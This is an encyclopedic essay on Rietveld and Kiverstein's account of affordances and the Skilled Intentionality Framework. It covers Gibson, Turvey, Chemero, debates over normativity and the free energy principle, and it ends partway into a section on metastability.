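# The Skilled Intentionality Framework and "A Rich Landscape of Affordances" by Erik Rietveld and Julian Kiverstein

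## Gibson's affordances and the dispute over what they are

In *A Rich Landscape of Affordances* (2014), Erik Rietveld and Julian Kiverstein claimed that the possibilities for action an environment offers depend on the skills of those who live in it. Humans have a great many skills, so in their view these possibilities go far beyond moving about and handling things. Rietveld is a philosopher at the University of Amsterdam who also runs the architecture and art studio RAAAF with Ronald Rietveld. Kiverstein is a philosopher of mind and cognitive science who developed the position with Erik Rietveld in Amsterdam.

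Their word for such a possibility, *affordance*, comes from the American psychologist James Gibson, who founded ecological psychology. This approach holds that animals perceive their surroundings directly, without building inner models of them. Gibson's followers have never agreed on what an affordance is, and whether the 2014 claim extends his approach or breaks with it depends largely on the answer.

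### What an environment offers

*The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of Gibson's 1979 book on visual perception, defines the affordances of an environment as "what it offers the animal", for good or ill. In *Богатый ландшафт аффордансов*, the authorised Russian translation of their article, Rietveld and Kiverstein (2024) point out that an earthworm can drag a fallen leaf into a burrow, while a gardener who knows how to work a leaf blower can clear it off the path. The leaf has the same weight and shape in both cases, but it affords the worm and the gardener different things because they have different abilities.

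Most of Gibson's examples concern bodies and surfaces. Ground that is nearly horizontal, nearly flat, extended and rigid affords standing. A physicist could measure all four properties in standard units, but how extended and rigid the ground must be depends on the animal's size and weight. A pond that holds up a water bug will not hold up a horse. If the surface is also knee-high, it affords sitting, though knee-high for an adult is too high for a child. A person can grasp a five-inch cube in one hand but not a ten-inch one. Some affordances are harmful, such as the falling off that the brink of a cliff affords.

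Gibson connected this with the ecologist's idea of a niche, which concerns how a species lives more than where it lives, and proposed that "a niche is a set of affordances". A kind of animal implies a kind of niche, and vice versa. But Gibson also insisted that the environment existed before animals did and may contain niches no species has ever occupied. So affordances are relative to animals, but animals don't create them. Gibson summed up by saying that an affordance is neither an objective property nor a subjective one, "or it is both if you like", which describes the difficulty accurately but hardly solves it.

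Gibson was clear that an affordance does not change when the observer's needs change. He was arguing against the Gestalt psychologist Kurt Koffka, who had noticed that things seem to invite actions, as a postbox invites posting a letter. Koffka called this the postbox's demand character, and held that the postbox has it only while someone needs to post something. Since the physical postbox does not change when a person finishes writing a letter, Koffka assigned the demand character to a second, experienced postbox. Gibson rejected this second postbox. He held that the real one affords posting a letter to people who write letters and live where there is a postal service, whether or not they have a letter to post. Everyone over six, he noted, knows what a postbox is for and where the nearest one is. A person with a letter to post does feel drawn to the postbox, but this attraction is temporary,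 and Gibson warned against confusing it with the affordance.

Measuring the postbox in Gibson's example against a human body would not reveal that it affords mailing, because a hand would fit the slot equally well in a country with no postal service. The postbox affords mailing because many people keep up a shared practice, which Gibson mentioned only in passing. He denied that there is a separate cultural environment, a world of mental products alongside the material one, and held that people have altered the one environment to change what it affords them. But that leaves open how a community's habits contribute to what a metal box affords.

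### Perceiving without inference

Gibson's account of seeing affordances begins with light. Surfaces give structure to the light they reflect to the eye. As the observer moves, much of this structure changes, but certain relations within it, which Gibson called invariants, stay constant. If a pattern occurs only where a particular kind of surface or event is present, it specifies that surface or event, and an animal that picks up the pattern perceives what is there. Ecological psychologists use the word "information" for this structure, which exists in the environment and is available to any animal with suitable senses.

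Gibson observed that the optical texture of an approaching object magnifies explosively just before a collision, and in 1976 the psychologist David Lee described this mathematically. Suppose an object of width S at distance Z approaches at a steady speed v. The angle it fills at the eye is roughly S/Z, and this angle grows at a rate of roughly Sv/Z². Dividing the angle by its rate of growth cancels the width and leaves Z/v, the time remaining before impact. An animal sensitive to this ratio does not need to work out the object's size, distance or speed.

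It is much less obvious that light could specify that something is good to eat. Gibson imagined a sceptic who grants that colour and texture are visible but insists that palatability has to be tasted. He replied that ripeness shows in the colour of a fruit's surface, and that when several invariants always occur together, their combination is itself an invariant, which a perceiver can pick up as a unit. He conceded that experimenters did not know how to measure such invariants, and asked them for exact mathematical descriptions instead of numbers. For the more complex affordances, then, the theory was a research programme, and most of the evidence had still to be found.

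James Gibson also had to explain perceptual mistakes. In an experiment by Eleanor Gibson and Richard Walk, many crawling infants patted a sturdy sheet of plate glass laid over a drop but still would not venture onto it. The glass would have held them, but the light reaching their eyes had the structure that a drop normally produces. An adult who walks into a closed glass door makes the reverse error. James Gibson called such cases the pick-up of misinformation. They show that a pattern in light guarantees the presence of its usual source only under certain conditions. Where plate glass is common, the pattern normally produced by a drop would specify a drop much less reliably than it does in a forest.

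Most cognitive psychologists assume that the senses supply far less information than Gibson thought. As Shaw, Turvey and Mace (1982) describe this view in *Ecological Psychology*, where they oppose it, the input to an animal's nervous system is an inadequate basis for knowing the world, because different arrangements of things can produce the same input. The animal must therefore add something of its own, whether stored memories, innate schemata or reasoning. The result is a mental representation, an inner state that stands for something in the world and can be accurate or inaccurate. On this view, affordances come late in the process. Vetter's *Perceiving Potentiality*, a philosophical study of what affordances are, quotes Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn's 1981 claim that the perception of affordances is "mediated by inference from prior detection of their shape, color, texture" and the like.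 Gibson reversed the order, holding that we ordinarily notice what we can do with a thing and attend to its separate qualities only when somebody, typically an experimenter, asks us to.

Shaw and colleagues argue against the inferential picture without relying on any particular finding about light. If perceivers need prior knowledge to make sense of poor input, they must have got that knowledge from somewhere. Appealing to evolution only moves the problem back, they argue, since at every stage some ancestor must already have reasoned in ways that fitted its surroundings, and poor input could not have taught it to. A cognitive psychologist can reply that natural selection favours useful assumptions even if no ancestor knew them to be true. This seems to explain how perceivers got the assumptions, but it gives no reason to think they need as many as the inferential picture requires. That depends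 on how much structure the light has, so the dispute returns to cases like Lee's.

### Turvey's dispositions

Michael Turvey, a psychologist at the University of Connecticut and one of the three opponents of inference just mentioned, tried to turn Gibson's loose definition into one that a science could use. He held that an affordance is a dispositional property of a thing. The standard example of such a property is solubility, which salt has even when dry and shows when it meets water. Dispositions come in pairs, since salt can dissolve in water only if water can dissolve salt, and which of the two we call the disposition and which its complement depends on what interests us. Turvey called the animal's half of the pair an *effectivity*, a capacity to bring about a particular action. For example, a crevice affords crawling into for a lizard because their widths match in the right way. The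 crevice has the affordance, the lizard has the effectivity, and in suitable circumstances the two together produce crawling.

A strong point in favor of Turvey's view is that it explains how an affordance can exist while nobody is using it. The psychologist Andrew Wilson defends Turvey on this point in a blog post, *Chemero 2009 chapter 7 affordances etc* (2011). He compares affordances to the solubility of salt, which depends on the electrical properties of its ions. Those properties persist whatever anyone does with the salt, and Wilson argues that the properties underlying an affordance persist in the same way.

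The account also provides a basis for direct perception. The marsh periwinkle, for example, is a snail that climbs plant stems. In its habitat, upright opaque surfaces of a certain height and breadth are lawfully climbable for the snail, and a certain pattern in the light lawfully accompanies such surfaces. Together, these laws mean that the pattern specifies something to climb. They need to hold only where periwinkles live.

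### Chemero's relations and the argument from failure

Other ecological psychologists disagreed with Turvey about what affordances are properties of. Thomas Stoffregen argued in *Affordances as Properties of the Animal-Environment System* (2003) that they belong to the animal and its environment together, not to either alone. Part of the reasoning, as Vetter reports it, is that perception can guide action without a further step of inference only if what an animal perceives already includes the animal itself. Seeing that a stair is climbable by creatures with legs of a certain length does not help a climber who doesn't also know the length of her own legs.

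Anthony Chemero, a philosopher of cognitive science, took a similar view in a 2003 article and a 2009 book. For Chemero, an affordance is a relation between features of a situation and an animal's abilities, much as being taller than someone is a relation between two people rather than a property of either person. Abilities matter here because measurements of the body cannot in general account for what the animal contributes. Early experiments on stair-climbing compared the height of a step with the length of the climber's leg, but a person with long enough legs who cannot lift them still cannot climb the stair.

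Chemero then argued that abilities are not dispositions. Someone who is well able to climb a step may still miss it, even when the ground is firm, there is no wind, and she is sober and in perfect health. Chemero held that a disposition cannot fail in this way, because it necessarily shows itself once the conditions for it are in place. Turvey agreed about dispositions, writing in a passage Vetter quotes that they "never fail to be actualized when conjoined with suitable circumstances". So if affordances correspond to abilities, a theory that pairs one disposition with another misdescribes the animal's side of the pair. Rietveld and Kiverstein accept this argument and build on it.

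A defender of Turvey could insist that if the climber missed the step, the circumstances were not suitable, perhaps because her attention wandered or a muscle fired late. That may be so, but if the miss is the only evidence of the lapse, the claim that dispositions never fail has become true by definition, and we learn nothing about climbing from it. Vetter, who agrees with Chemero about affordances but disagrees with Turvey about dispositions, has a better answer. Many philosophers think that a disposition need not show itself every time its conditions are met, and in Vetter's view a disposition requires only that the thing *can* behave in a certain way, more or less easily. A champagne glass can break very easily and a rock only with great difficulty, and there is no sharp line between them. Similarly, an infant can grasp a rattle of the right size even though most attempts will miss.

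If that is what dispositions are, the two camps' views are fairly close. A key and a door jointly have the potential for the key to open the door, and this joint potential is a relation between them. Vetter suggests that Chemero's relations are joint potentials of this kind, that Turvey's dispositions are the same potentials described from the side of the thing, and that the debate is therefore "somewhat moot".

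This is persuasive as a point about metaphysics, but it does not fully answer the argument from failure. A glass that survives a fall has not failed at anything, whereas the climber who misses her step has done badly by a standard that applies to climbing. How easily a behaviour could occur does not determine whether it is better or worse than another. Chemero's example depends on the difference between doing a thing well and doing it badly, and that difference remains even if Chemero was wrong to think that dispositions never fail.

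Accounts of affordances also differ over whose abilities count. Chemero and most defenders of dispositional views treat an affordance as relative to an individual animal, so a stair may be climbable for a parent but not for a toddler. Edward Reed, another follower of Gibson, related affordances to whole populations instead. Rietveld and Kiverstein agree with Chemero that affordances are relations, but their definition is closer to Reed's view because it appeals to the abilities found in a form of life, Wittgenstein's term for the settled ways of acting of a kind of animal or a human community.

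### Beyond reaching and climbing

Turvey's and Chemero's accounts both grew out of research on a narrow range of behaviour. Turvey's stock examples are grabbing, climbing, digging, crawling and leaping, and Chemero's is a person on a step. *A Rich Landscape of Affordances* describes it as a "widespread assumption" that affordances have to do mainly with locomotion and with manual actions such as reaching and grasping. Researchers focused on these actions because they are easier to measure. An experimenter can vary the height of a stair, compare it with the length of a person's leg and ask whether they could climb it, but has no comparable way to measure whether a remark affords a polite refusal.

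Gibson also applied the concept of affordances to social life, holding that what other people afford covers everything that has social significance for human beings. In his account, buyers and sellers perceive what they afford one another just as predators and prey do. He called the affordances of human behaviour "staggering" once speech, pictures and writing are considered, but he put the subject off, remarking only that these still have to be perceived. His successors mostly did not pursue the subject. Rietveld and Kiverstein note that ecological psychology does not usually deal with the human practice of explaining one's actions and asking others for their reasons.

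Critics think the gap has a deeper cause than neglect. The climber can see a step because light from it reaches her eyes, but someone planning next summer's holiday or wondering whether a law is just is thinking about something that reflects no light to anyone at the time. If perceiving an affordance means picking up structure that the thing itself has put into the surroundings, it is hard to see what such a person would pick up, and an inner state that stands in for the absent thing looks like the obvious alternative. Neither Turvey's account of affordances as dispositions nor Chemero's account of them as relations, as it stands, explains how a skilled person goes from perceiving a step to thinking about a holiday or a law.

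## Affordances defined by a form of life

Rietveld and Kiverstein widened the range of affordances by changing whose abilities affordances depend on. They started from Gibson's link between an animal's niche and its way of life. For example, what a stream affords a beaver depends on how beavers live, which includes damming streams.

When applied to humans, the phrase "way of life" can mean either the life that all humans share or the life of a particular culture or trade. Academics and craftsmen have a lot in common but also do many things differently, and Rietveld and Kiverstein agree with the anthropologist Tim Ingold that much of what we call cultural diversity is a diversity of skills. They therefore chose Wittgenstein's term "form of life", which can refer to settled ways of acting shared by the whole species or specific to one practice. They also apply it to other animals, such as cats,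 earthworms and weaver birds, as Wittgenstein did to lions.

Rietveld and Kiverstein describe a human form of life at three levels, which they illustrate with William Whyte's 1980 film about small public spaces in New York. Whyte filmed people sitting in Paley Park with a time-lapse camera. From above, he saw that day after day men tended to take the front row and women the back. At eye level, people seemed to sit wherever they liked. A woman who picks a chair there is doing something humans in general do, taking part in a local practice, and making her own choice. Rietveld and Kiverstein need all three descriptions because, in their view, an affordance depends on a practice but only individuals can act on it.

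### What the new wording changes

On Rietveld and Kiverstein's definition, an affordance relates aspects of the material environment to the "abilities available in a form of life" (quoted in Einarsson and Ziemke, 2017, *Exploring the Multi-Layered Affordances of Composing and Performing Interactive Music*). Both halves of the definition are new, since Chemero had written of features of the environment and the abilities of organisms.

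Defining affordances by a form of life means that they can exist regardless of who is present. In his 2009 book, Chemero described an animal's abilities and its affordances as influencing each other in real time. Rietveld and Kiverstein point out that if affordances existed only in relation to an organism here and now, an empty school or a palace closed to visitors would afford nothing. They find this conclusion absurd, and also harmful because it encourages people to let usable buildings go to waste. They acknowledge that Chemero says elsewhere in the book that affordances do not depend on any particular animal perceiving them, but they think his newer theory leaves this unclear.

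Oddly, Rietveld and Kiverstein's definition implies that a stair a parent can climb affords climbing in the human form of life even when a toddler cannot climb it. The toddler merely lacks the ability to use the affordance. Likewise, a piano affords playing a sonata even in a house where nobody plays. This makes sense if affordances are shared resources, as Reed thought. But it means that we could not tell from a list of a room's affordances what a given person can do in it, because that also depends on the person's skills and on whether they are tired or ill.

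Rietveld and Kiverstein preferred "aspects" to "features" because human surroundings have been "sculpted by our sociocultural practices into a sociomaterial environment" (quoted in Einarsson and Ziemke). People who post letters, for instance, have learned to pick out the slot from the rest of the postbox. *The field and landscape of affordances* (Kiverstein, van Dijk and Rietveld, 2019) uses the example of Broadway, which people travelling by horse, car and bus have shaped over a long time. Builders also shaped it by putting sidewalks at the edges and turning the traffic lights to face drivers. All this now limits where a car can go. By then, the definition had changed to refer to "the sociomaterial environment in flux".

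### Doing it well or badly

Chemero's sober, healthy climber who misses a step shows that abilities can fail. Rietveld and Kiverstein also want to explain what makes something a failure. In their example, someone who has recently moved to the Netherlands misses a step on the steep stairs up to an Amsterdam apartment. This person can climb stairs well, but with habits that do not suit these stairs. Rietveld introduced the term *situated normativity* in 2008 for the distinction between better and worse action in a concrete situation. A skilled person usually feels this distinction without thinking about it. When two strangers talk and one stands too close, the other feels uneasy and steps back, though neither could say what the correct distance is. In a crowded elevator, that distance would be much smaller.

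A child learning colour words acquires such a feeling largely by imitation. Adults praise the child for using a word in the usual way and correct other uses, until the right word simply comes. Rietveld and Kiverstein follow Wittgenstein in denying that the adults thereby decide by majority opinion what is red. The adults share a way of using the word, and they can do so without holding any opinion about it.

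Much of this learning is learning what to attend to, which Gibson called the education of attention. Ingold describes novice hunters who went into the forest with experienced ones and were told what to look for. They learned to tell by touching a track how long ago the animal had passed and how fast it was moving. The instructions made sense only in the forest, when the novice was touching the track. *Socio-cultural norms in ecological psychology* adds that social training gives people habitual preferences, so that in a given setting they notice and act on some affordances more readily than others. If so, a person can conform to a norm without representing it in the brain.

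Tripping on the staircase and misusing a colour word seem to be different kinds of mistake. Steep stairs would trip a newcomer even if nobody had ever held a view on how to climb them, but a child could not learn from red things alone that English speakers call them "red". Rietveld and Kiverstein reply in effect that skilled action has to suit both other people and the materials at hand, and that practices grew out of long adjustment to materials. This is plausible as history, but it does not settle whether tripping and misnaming are wrong in the same sense.

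### Are the affordances themselves normative?

Heras-Escribano and de Pinedo (2016) argue in *Are affordances normative?* that affordances in themselves "lack correctness criteria". They were arguing against Chemero, who had inferred that affordances are normative because abilities are. Heras Escribano's University of Granada doctoral thesis, *Affordances* (2015), gives the reasoning at length.

It begins with the difference between perceiving an affordance and using it. A footballer may see that a ball can be kicked and then miskick it because of a muscle problem, which is a failure of action rather than perception. Heras Escribano adds that, for most ecological psychologists, perception cannot go wrong in the ordinary sense. They would say that even Gibson's adult who walks into a glass door merely lacked information that a little dirt on the glass would have supplied. The psychologist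 Sverker Runeson disagreed, citing a distorted room that looks rectangular, so that people inside it look like giants or dwarfs. Heras Escribano replies that an observer who keeps exploring will eventually get rid of the illusion, but concedes that this part of the case is open to debate.

Heras Escribano puts more weight on Wittgenstein's argument that nobody can follow a rule privately. Someone following a rule must be able to get it wrong while believing they have it right. A solitary animal has nobody to correct it, so it has no way to distinguish being right from believing it is right. It can succeed or fail at getting food, but for Heras Escribano success is not the same as correctness. If affordances were normative, every solitary animal would have norms, and he thinks this makes no sense.

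Heras Escribano also imagines a football team that has already won the league. The coach wants one player to finish as the season's top scorer, and tells the others to pass to that player instead of shooting. A teammate in front of the goal can see that the ball affords kicking just as it did last week, but shooting would now be wrong because the coach's instructions have changed.

Much of this is no objection to Rietveld and Kiverstein, who also locate the standards in shared practices and apply them mainly to what people do with affordances. Heras-Escribano and de Pinedo accept that using an affordance can be right or wrong by social standards. But the two sides disagree about some cases. Rietveld and Kiverstein say that a red pen does not afford filling in a customs form that has to be completed in blue, partly because of its ink and partly because of the rules for such forms. Heras-Escribano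 could treat the pen like the ball, and say that it affords writing on the form although a rule forbids it. The best reply is that marking the form and validly completing it are different actions, and that only the rules make completing it possible. This seems right for completing customs forms, scoring goals and posting letters, which nobody could do without the practice, but it gives no reason to think that the graspability of a cup is normative.

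Rietveld and Kiverstein's account of norms is harder to apply to animals. They credit weaver birds with skill, and a skill can be exercised well or badly. But they trace the standards for human skill to customs, and it is unclear what would play that role for an earthworm. In 2021 Rietveld and a co-author extended situated normativity to explicit rules, such as those of chess, which a beginner has to recall before moving a piece and a good player no longer thinks about. They did not discuss Heras-Escribano and de Pinedo's objection, and they expressly set aside whether there are norms without social practices.

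Heras-Escribano continues to defend the social view in the chapter *The normativity of affordances* (2019), which takes up Rietveld's own example of keeping an appropriate distance from others in an elevator. *In the Pursuit of an Ecological and Enactive Theory of Affordances* (Sepúlveda–Pedro, 2021), a review of the book containing that chapter, objects to limiting norms to human social conventions. It defends the enactive approach, on which a living thing has its own norms because it must act to stay alive. The dispute is partly about the word "norm". Both sides can agree that a worm may plug its burrow badly, and Heras-Escribano would only deny that the worm has done something incorrect.

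### Chairs, colours and pianos

Rietveld and Kiverstein argue that affordances are real even though they depend on human customs, because they do not depend on what any particular person is doing or experiencing. The chairs in an office afford sitting at night, when the building is empty, because of how the chairs are built and because people have the ability to sit on them. This is an easy case, and Turvey could say much the same about it.

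They compare affordances with colours. Following the philosopher John McDowell, they hold that colours depend on our practices of naming and sorting them but not on anyone's experience on a particular occasion. A tie has its colour even when nobody is looking, and people learn to judge it properly by taking the tie into daylight. In support, they cite metamers, surfaces that reflect light differently but match in colour.

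Metamers are weak evidence for this, because such matches depend on the receptors in the eye and would presumably occur in people with no colour words. Rietveld has since relied on a case that provides better evidence. In 2004 the psychologists Davidoff and Roberson described a patient, LEW, who had lost the use of colour words and could no longer sort samples into colour groups normally. LEW compared the samples slowly, two at a time, and the groups did not "pop out". A single case is not conclusive, but it suggests that colour categories depend on language in a way that matching two samples does not. That would support the comparison with postboxes and customs forms better than the comparison with chairs.

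Practices can also disappear. Rietveld and Kiverstein say that if people permanently lost the knowledge of how to play the piano, pianos would stop affording music. Similarly, if a kind of animal died out, its niche would disappear too, though the materials might still afford something to other creatures. They say this doesn't make affordances less real, because practices in turn depend on materials. For example, nobody could have taken up scuba diving before there was equipment for breathing under water.

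### Oil paint before anyone made it

Rietveld and Kiverstein argue that affordances can also exist before anyone uses them. Before the invention of oil paint, painters mixed pigment with egg yolk or with glue dissolved in water, and people used drying oils for other purposes. On their view, drying oils already afforded making oil paint, because the skill of mixing pigment into a liquid binder existed.

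This could make affordances too plentiful. Medieval glassmakers could melt sand, and sand is a source of the silicon in computer chips, but it would be strange to say that a beach in 1300 afforded making a computer. Rietveld and Kiverstein can reply that too many of the necessary skills did not exist, whereas the painter only had to apply an existing skill to a new material. This distinction is reasonable, but they do not say how different the new material or action may be before it requires a new skill. They acknowledge that the relation between innovation and affordances needs serious research.

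On this view, drying oils acquired a new affordance when people learned to mix pigments with binders, even though nothing in the oils changed. This is possible because affordances are supposed to be relations, and something can enter a new relation without changing itself, as when a father becomes shorter than his growing daughter. Sepúlveda–Pedro remarks, in discussing dispositions, that we cannot deny that gold was malleable before humans learned to make jewellery. Rietveld and Kiverstein can agree, since malleability is a property of the gold. They need only deny that gold afforded making jewellery before anyone had the relevant skills.

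Even with the line drawn there, the landscape contains an enormous number of affordances, because every successful use of an existing skill on a material nobody has yet tried counts as one. Rietveld and Kiverstein would probably welcome this, since they call the landscape rich and think that people ignore most of it. A greater difficulty is that we know drying oils afforded paint because somebody eventually made some. Before then, nobody could have distinguished this affordance from a mixture that would never dry. Rietveld and Kiverstein show that people can seek out such possibilities by describing a course on reusing vacant buildings at the Sandberg Institute, an art school in Amsterdam. Students worked in distant fields such as biology and container shipping, and came back with unusual proposals. This is encouraging, but the course did not compare them with students who stayed in the studio.

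The oil-paint argument also applies to the piano. Suppose everyone forgot how to play the piano but some people could still play the organ. By the reasoning about drying oils, pianos would still afford music, because organists could apply their existing skill to them. Pianos would stop affording music only if related skills disappeared as well. "Available in a form of life" therefore has to include some things that nobody has yet learned to do, and the definition leaves open how many.

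### Does the shared environment depend on experience?

Rietveld and Kiverstein call all the affordances available to a form of life its landscape. Kiverstein and colleagues connect the landscape with Koffka's distinction between the geographical environment, which is there for everyone, and the behavioural environment, in which an individual acts. In Koffka's example, a rider crossed the frozen Lake of Constance believing it was a snow-covered plain, and dropped dead of shock when he learned what it was. Gibson took the behavioural environment to be a private world. Kiverstein and colleagues think it can be the shared world as it appears to one individual, since the plain the rider saw was the lake. On this reading, the landscape corresponds to Koffka's geographical environment, and the field, meaning the affordances that stand out for an individual, corresponds to the behavioural environment.

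They also deny that the landscape has a "ready-made structure". People maintain and alter it by acting, and the landscape always leaves other ways of acting open, as when a driver takes to the sidewalk to avoid an obstacle. This fits Broadway well, but it is in some tension with the claim that the affordance of making oil paint was already there for someone to find.

Edward Baggs and Chemero divide the environment in a similar way. Their *habitat* is the physical world considered in relation to a typical member of a species, and it persists across generations. An individual's *Umwelt*, a term they take from the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, is the surroundings as they exist for that animal, given its skills and needs. When someone learns to fly a plane, her habitat stays the same but her Umwelt becomes richer, and a light on the flight deck may now prompt her to act. Baggs and Chemero hope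 to reconcile the theories of the previous section by treating affordances as dispositions in the habitat and as relations in the Umwelt.

Kiverstein and colleagues note that the habitat and the landscape are not quite the same. The landscape includes the affordances of a cockpit because flying a plane is among the abilities available in the human form of life, but the habitat probably does not, since a typical human cannot fly a plane.

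Kiverstein has since come to object to both distinctions. In 2023 he and a co-author argued that the distinctions describe the shared environment in terms of physical properties or regular behaviour, without reference to experience. If the affordances an individual experiences are a subset of those in the shared environment, they argued, the individual's experience would ultimately have to be explained in physical or behavioural terms too. They proposed instead that all affordances are experienced relations. They drew on William James, who held that we never perceive a thing by itself but always with a fringe of felt connections to other things. Someone who sees a book sees something to read and, less distinctly, something that could prop a door open. A scientist who describes an affordance as a physical disposition has abstracted it from this experience.

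Kiverstein still holds that an affordance exists whether or not anyone is observing it, and that it belongs to a world people share. James had made the organization of experience depend on the individual's interests. Kiverstein and his 2023 co-author corrected this with the help of the phenomenologist Aron Gurwitsch, who observed that an inkwell looks in place on a desk and out of place on a piano because of how people in our society use inkwells. But Kiverstein has revised his account of the relation itself. "A Rich Landscape of Affordances" (2014) defined an affordance as a relation between the environment and abilities, which one could identify by watching what people regularly do. The 2023 work, which Rietveld did not co-author, defined it as a relation between the environment and creatures that experience it, so that no description that leaves experience out could say fully what an affordance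 is.

The argument for this revision is not conclusive. A person's friends are a subset of people, and whether someone is a friend depends on feelings, but it does not follow that people in general exist only in relation to feelings. Similarly, some affordances could come to matter in an individual's experience even if affordances in general did not depend on experience. The revision also makes the oil-paint case harder to explain. Kiverstein and his co-author say that an affordance continues to exist as long as practical life maintains its meaning, but before the invention of oil paint there was no such meaning to maintain. They could say that the possibility lay somewhere in the fringe of a painter's experience of oil. But if no painter had ever thought of it, it is hard to see what would make that true apart from the painter's skills and the properties of the oil, which the 2014 definition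 already mentioned.

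## How a person responds to only some affordances

If a room affords everything that people with human skills could do in it, nearly all of its affordances are irrelevant to any one person who walks in. Yet a skilled person usually does something fitting at once, without considering the alternatives. Rietveld and Kiverstein link this to a problem raised by Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and critic of artificial intelligence, who challenged cognitive science to explain how an agent finds an action that suits its situation when it could do countless other things.

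Rietveld and Kiverstein use *skilled intentionality* to mean a person's selective engagement with several affordances at once. In philosophy, intentionality is the way a thought or action is directed at something. Rietveld, Kiverstein and their co-workers built the Skilled Intentionality Framework around this idea to explain how a person responds selectively, without assuming that the person surveys the options and picks one.

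### From concern to action

Which affordances stand out to a person depends on their skills and their *concerns*, meaning their needs, interests and preferences. A door handle, like Gibson's postbox, stands out only to people who have a use for it at the moment.

Rietveld borrowed the term *action readiness* from Nico Frijda, a Dutch psychologist of emotion, to describe what happens in the body of someone who feels this attraction. Action readiness is a bodily state between having an ability and using it. Frijda held that such a state is the key part of an emotion, so a frightened person, for instance, is already prepared to get away from something. Rietveld extended the idea to everyday objects such as handles and cups. When an affordance bears on a person's concerns, the body gets ready to act on it, and the person experiences this readiness as a pull from the thing. The affordance is then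 called a solicitation. Usually several states of readiness are active together, and what the person does results from their interaction.

This leaves open why the interaction should tend towards a fitting action. To explain this, Rietveld and Kiverstein rely on the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who observed that every picture in a gallery has a distance from which it is best seen. A visitor who stands too close feels a slight tension and steps back until it goes away, usually without thinking about the distance. Merleau-Ponty called the best bodily relation to a situation an optimal grip. In *Self-organization, free energy minimization, and optimal grip on a field of affordances* (2014), Bruineberg and Rietveld treat the tendency towards such a grip as a basic concern of all living things. In their view, a skilled person doesn't need a goal in mind to improve a situation, because the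 affordances that would improve it are generally the ones that solicit action.

The place a person is in also affects which affordances they respond to. Calling a waiter is relevant in a restaurant but not in a supermarket, and a person who knows restaurants walks in ready for waiters, menus and bills. Bruineberg and Rietveld describe the affordances of things as nested within those of places, with a place's affordances shaping behaviour over an hour or so and those of the things in it over seconds.

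Rietveld and Kiverstein mention that one of them, while typing the article, was drinking from a coffee cup beside the laptop without noticing. Suppose the desk also has some plants on it. The cup affords drinking, but it also affords throwing, and reading out the name of the coffee house printed on it. The plants afford watering. While a sentence is going well, the keyboard solicits typing and the rest of the desk hardly matters. Then the writer's mouth gets dry. The readiness to reach for the cup, already present in the background, grows stronger, and at the next pause the writer picks it up. Drinking removes the dryness, so the cup stops soliciting and the keyboard solicits typing again. Meanwhile the writer has half noticed that the leaves are drooping. Watering the plants can wait until the end of the paragraph, but the writer already anticipates doing it. A visitor who had never kept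 plants might see the same leaves and feel no pull at all, because they lack the skill. And if a fire alarm went off, the door would solicit more than anything on the desk.

This description is believable, but it could be made to fit almost any action. If we say that the cup was relevant because the writer reached for it, and that the writer reached for it because it was relevant, we have explained nothing. We need a way to identify a person's concerns and skills other than watching what they do next. The account also may not depend on the 2014 definition of affordances, since Andrew Wilson, who treats affordances as dispositions, thinks that selection doesn't require relational affordances.

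### Free energy

Bruineberg and Rietveld tried to describe the same process in terms that a neuroscientist could model. They began with self-organisation, in which order appears in a system that nothing directs. When a thin layer of liquid is heated from below, heat at first passes through it without visible movement. Above a critical difference in temperature between bottom and top, the liquid starts to turn over in regular rolls. This difference drives the rolls, which reduce it by carrying heat upwards. Bruineberg and Rietveld propose that a relevant affordance works like the difference in temperature. It sets off an action that uses it up, as drinking the coffee uses up its pull.

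They admit that the comparison is loose. The liquid responds to one difference, whereas a person usually has several solicitations to deal with. The liquid also can't control how much heat it receives, but an animal can look for food.

For a more general account, they turned to neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle. An animal that stays alive keeps itself within a small range of the states it could be in. A fish, for example, stays in water. Over time, an animal therefore has to avoid states that would be improbable for its kind. The standard measure of a sensory event's improbability is surprisal, the negative natural logarithm of the event's probability. An event with a probability of one half has a surprisal of about 0.7, and one with a probability of one in a thousand has a surprisal of about 6.9.

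An animal can't work out surprisal directly, because that would require knowing the whole range of states it will be in over time. Friston's *free energy* is a quantity that is never smaller than the surprisal and that depends only on things within the animal's reach: its sensory states and its own internal dynamics. In Friston's terms these internal dynamics are a "generative model", which makes some sensory states expected and others not. Free energy is the surprisal under that model plus a further amount, never negative, for how badly the animal's present internal state fits its sensations. Keeping free energy low therefore keeps surprisal low. (It has nothing to do with the free energy of physics and chemistry, apart from a similar mathematical form.)

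Bruineberg and Rietveld describe free energy as roughly a measure of "*dis-attunedness*" between an animal's internal dynamics and what is going on outside it. The animal can reduce free energy in two ways. Its internal dynamics can change to suit what is outside, which Friston calls perception, or it can act so that what is outside comes to suit its internal dynamics. For example, a dancer who hears the opening bars of a tango reduces the mismatch internally by settling into the right pattern of movement, and then reduces it through action by shifting a foot to keep time with a partner. On this account, a solicitation is a mismatch that action can remove, and the tendency towards an optimal grip is how a person experiences continuously reducing free energy.

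The mathematics is useful because it puts perception and action on a single scale, so stepping back from a painting and getting used to its brushwork count as two ways of closing the same gap. It also offers a possible counterpart in the brain for the nesting of affordances. Kiebel and colleagues had shown that a system of coupled rhythms, in which slow rhythms limit fast ones, can respond quickly to complicated surroundings. The slow rhythm might correspond to dancing a tango and the fast ones to single steps. A small error would then alter only a step, while a change in the music would replace the whole pattern.

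But the mathematics doesn't determine what anyone will find relevant. The model treats the writer's concern as an expectation, so the writer drinks because the writer's internal dynamics "expect" a moist mouth. Bruineberg and Rietveld like this, since most neuroscience takes a goal for granted without explaining how the animal came to have that goal rather than another. The same question seems to arise about expectations, though, because somebody has to specify them before the model can predict whether the writer will drink or finish the sentence. Bruineberg and Rietveld would say that the expectations come from the history of a person's skills, which is reasonable but isn't part of the principle.

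The free energy principle is also supposed to hold for every organism that stays alive, including clumsy people, so it can't by itself distinguish a good grip from a poor one. Bruineberg and Rietveld don't calculate anyone's free energy during an activity, and their identification of felt tension with free energy remains a proposal. They say their approach avoids the problem of context by starting from the fact that people keep a grip on many affordances at once, but that fact is what needed explaining.

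### The boxers

A person absorbed in one activity has to be able to drop it. Bruineberg and Rietveld explain this by *metastability*, a term from the study of coupled systems for a state in which the parts tend both to coordinate and to act independently. A metastable system is drawn towards a pattern, stays near it for a while, and leaves without a push, whereas a light switch stays in either of its two stable positions until somebody pushes it. If skilled people are like metastable systems, a small cue could be enough to move them from one activity to another.

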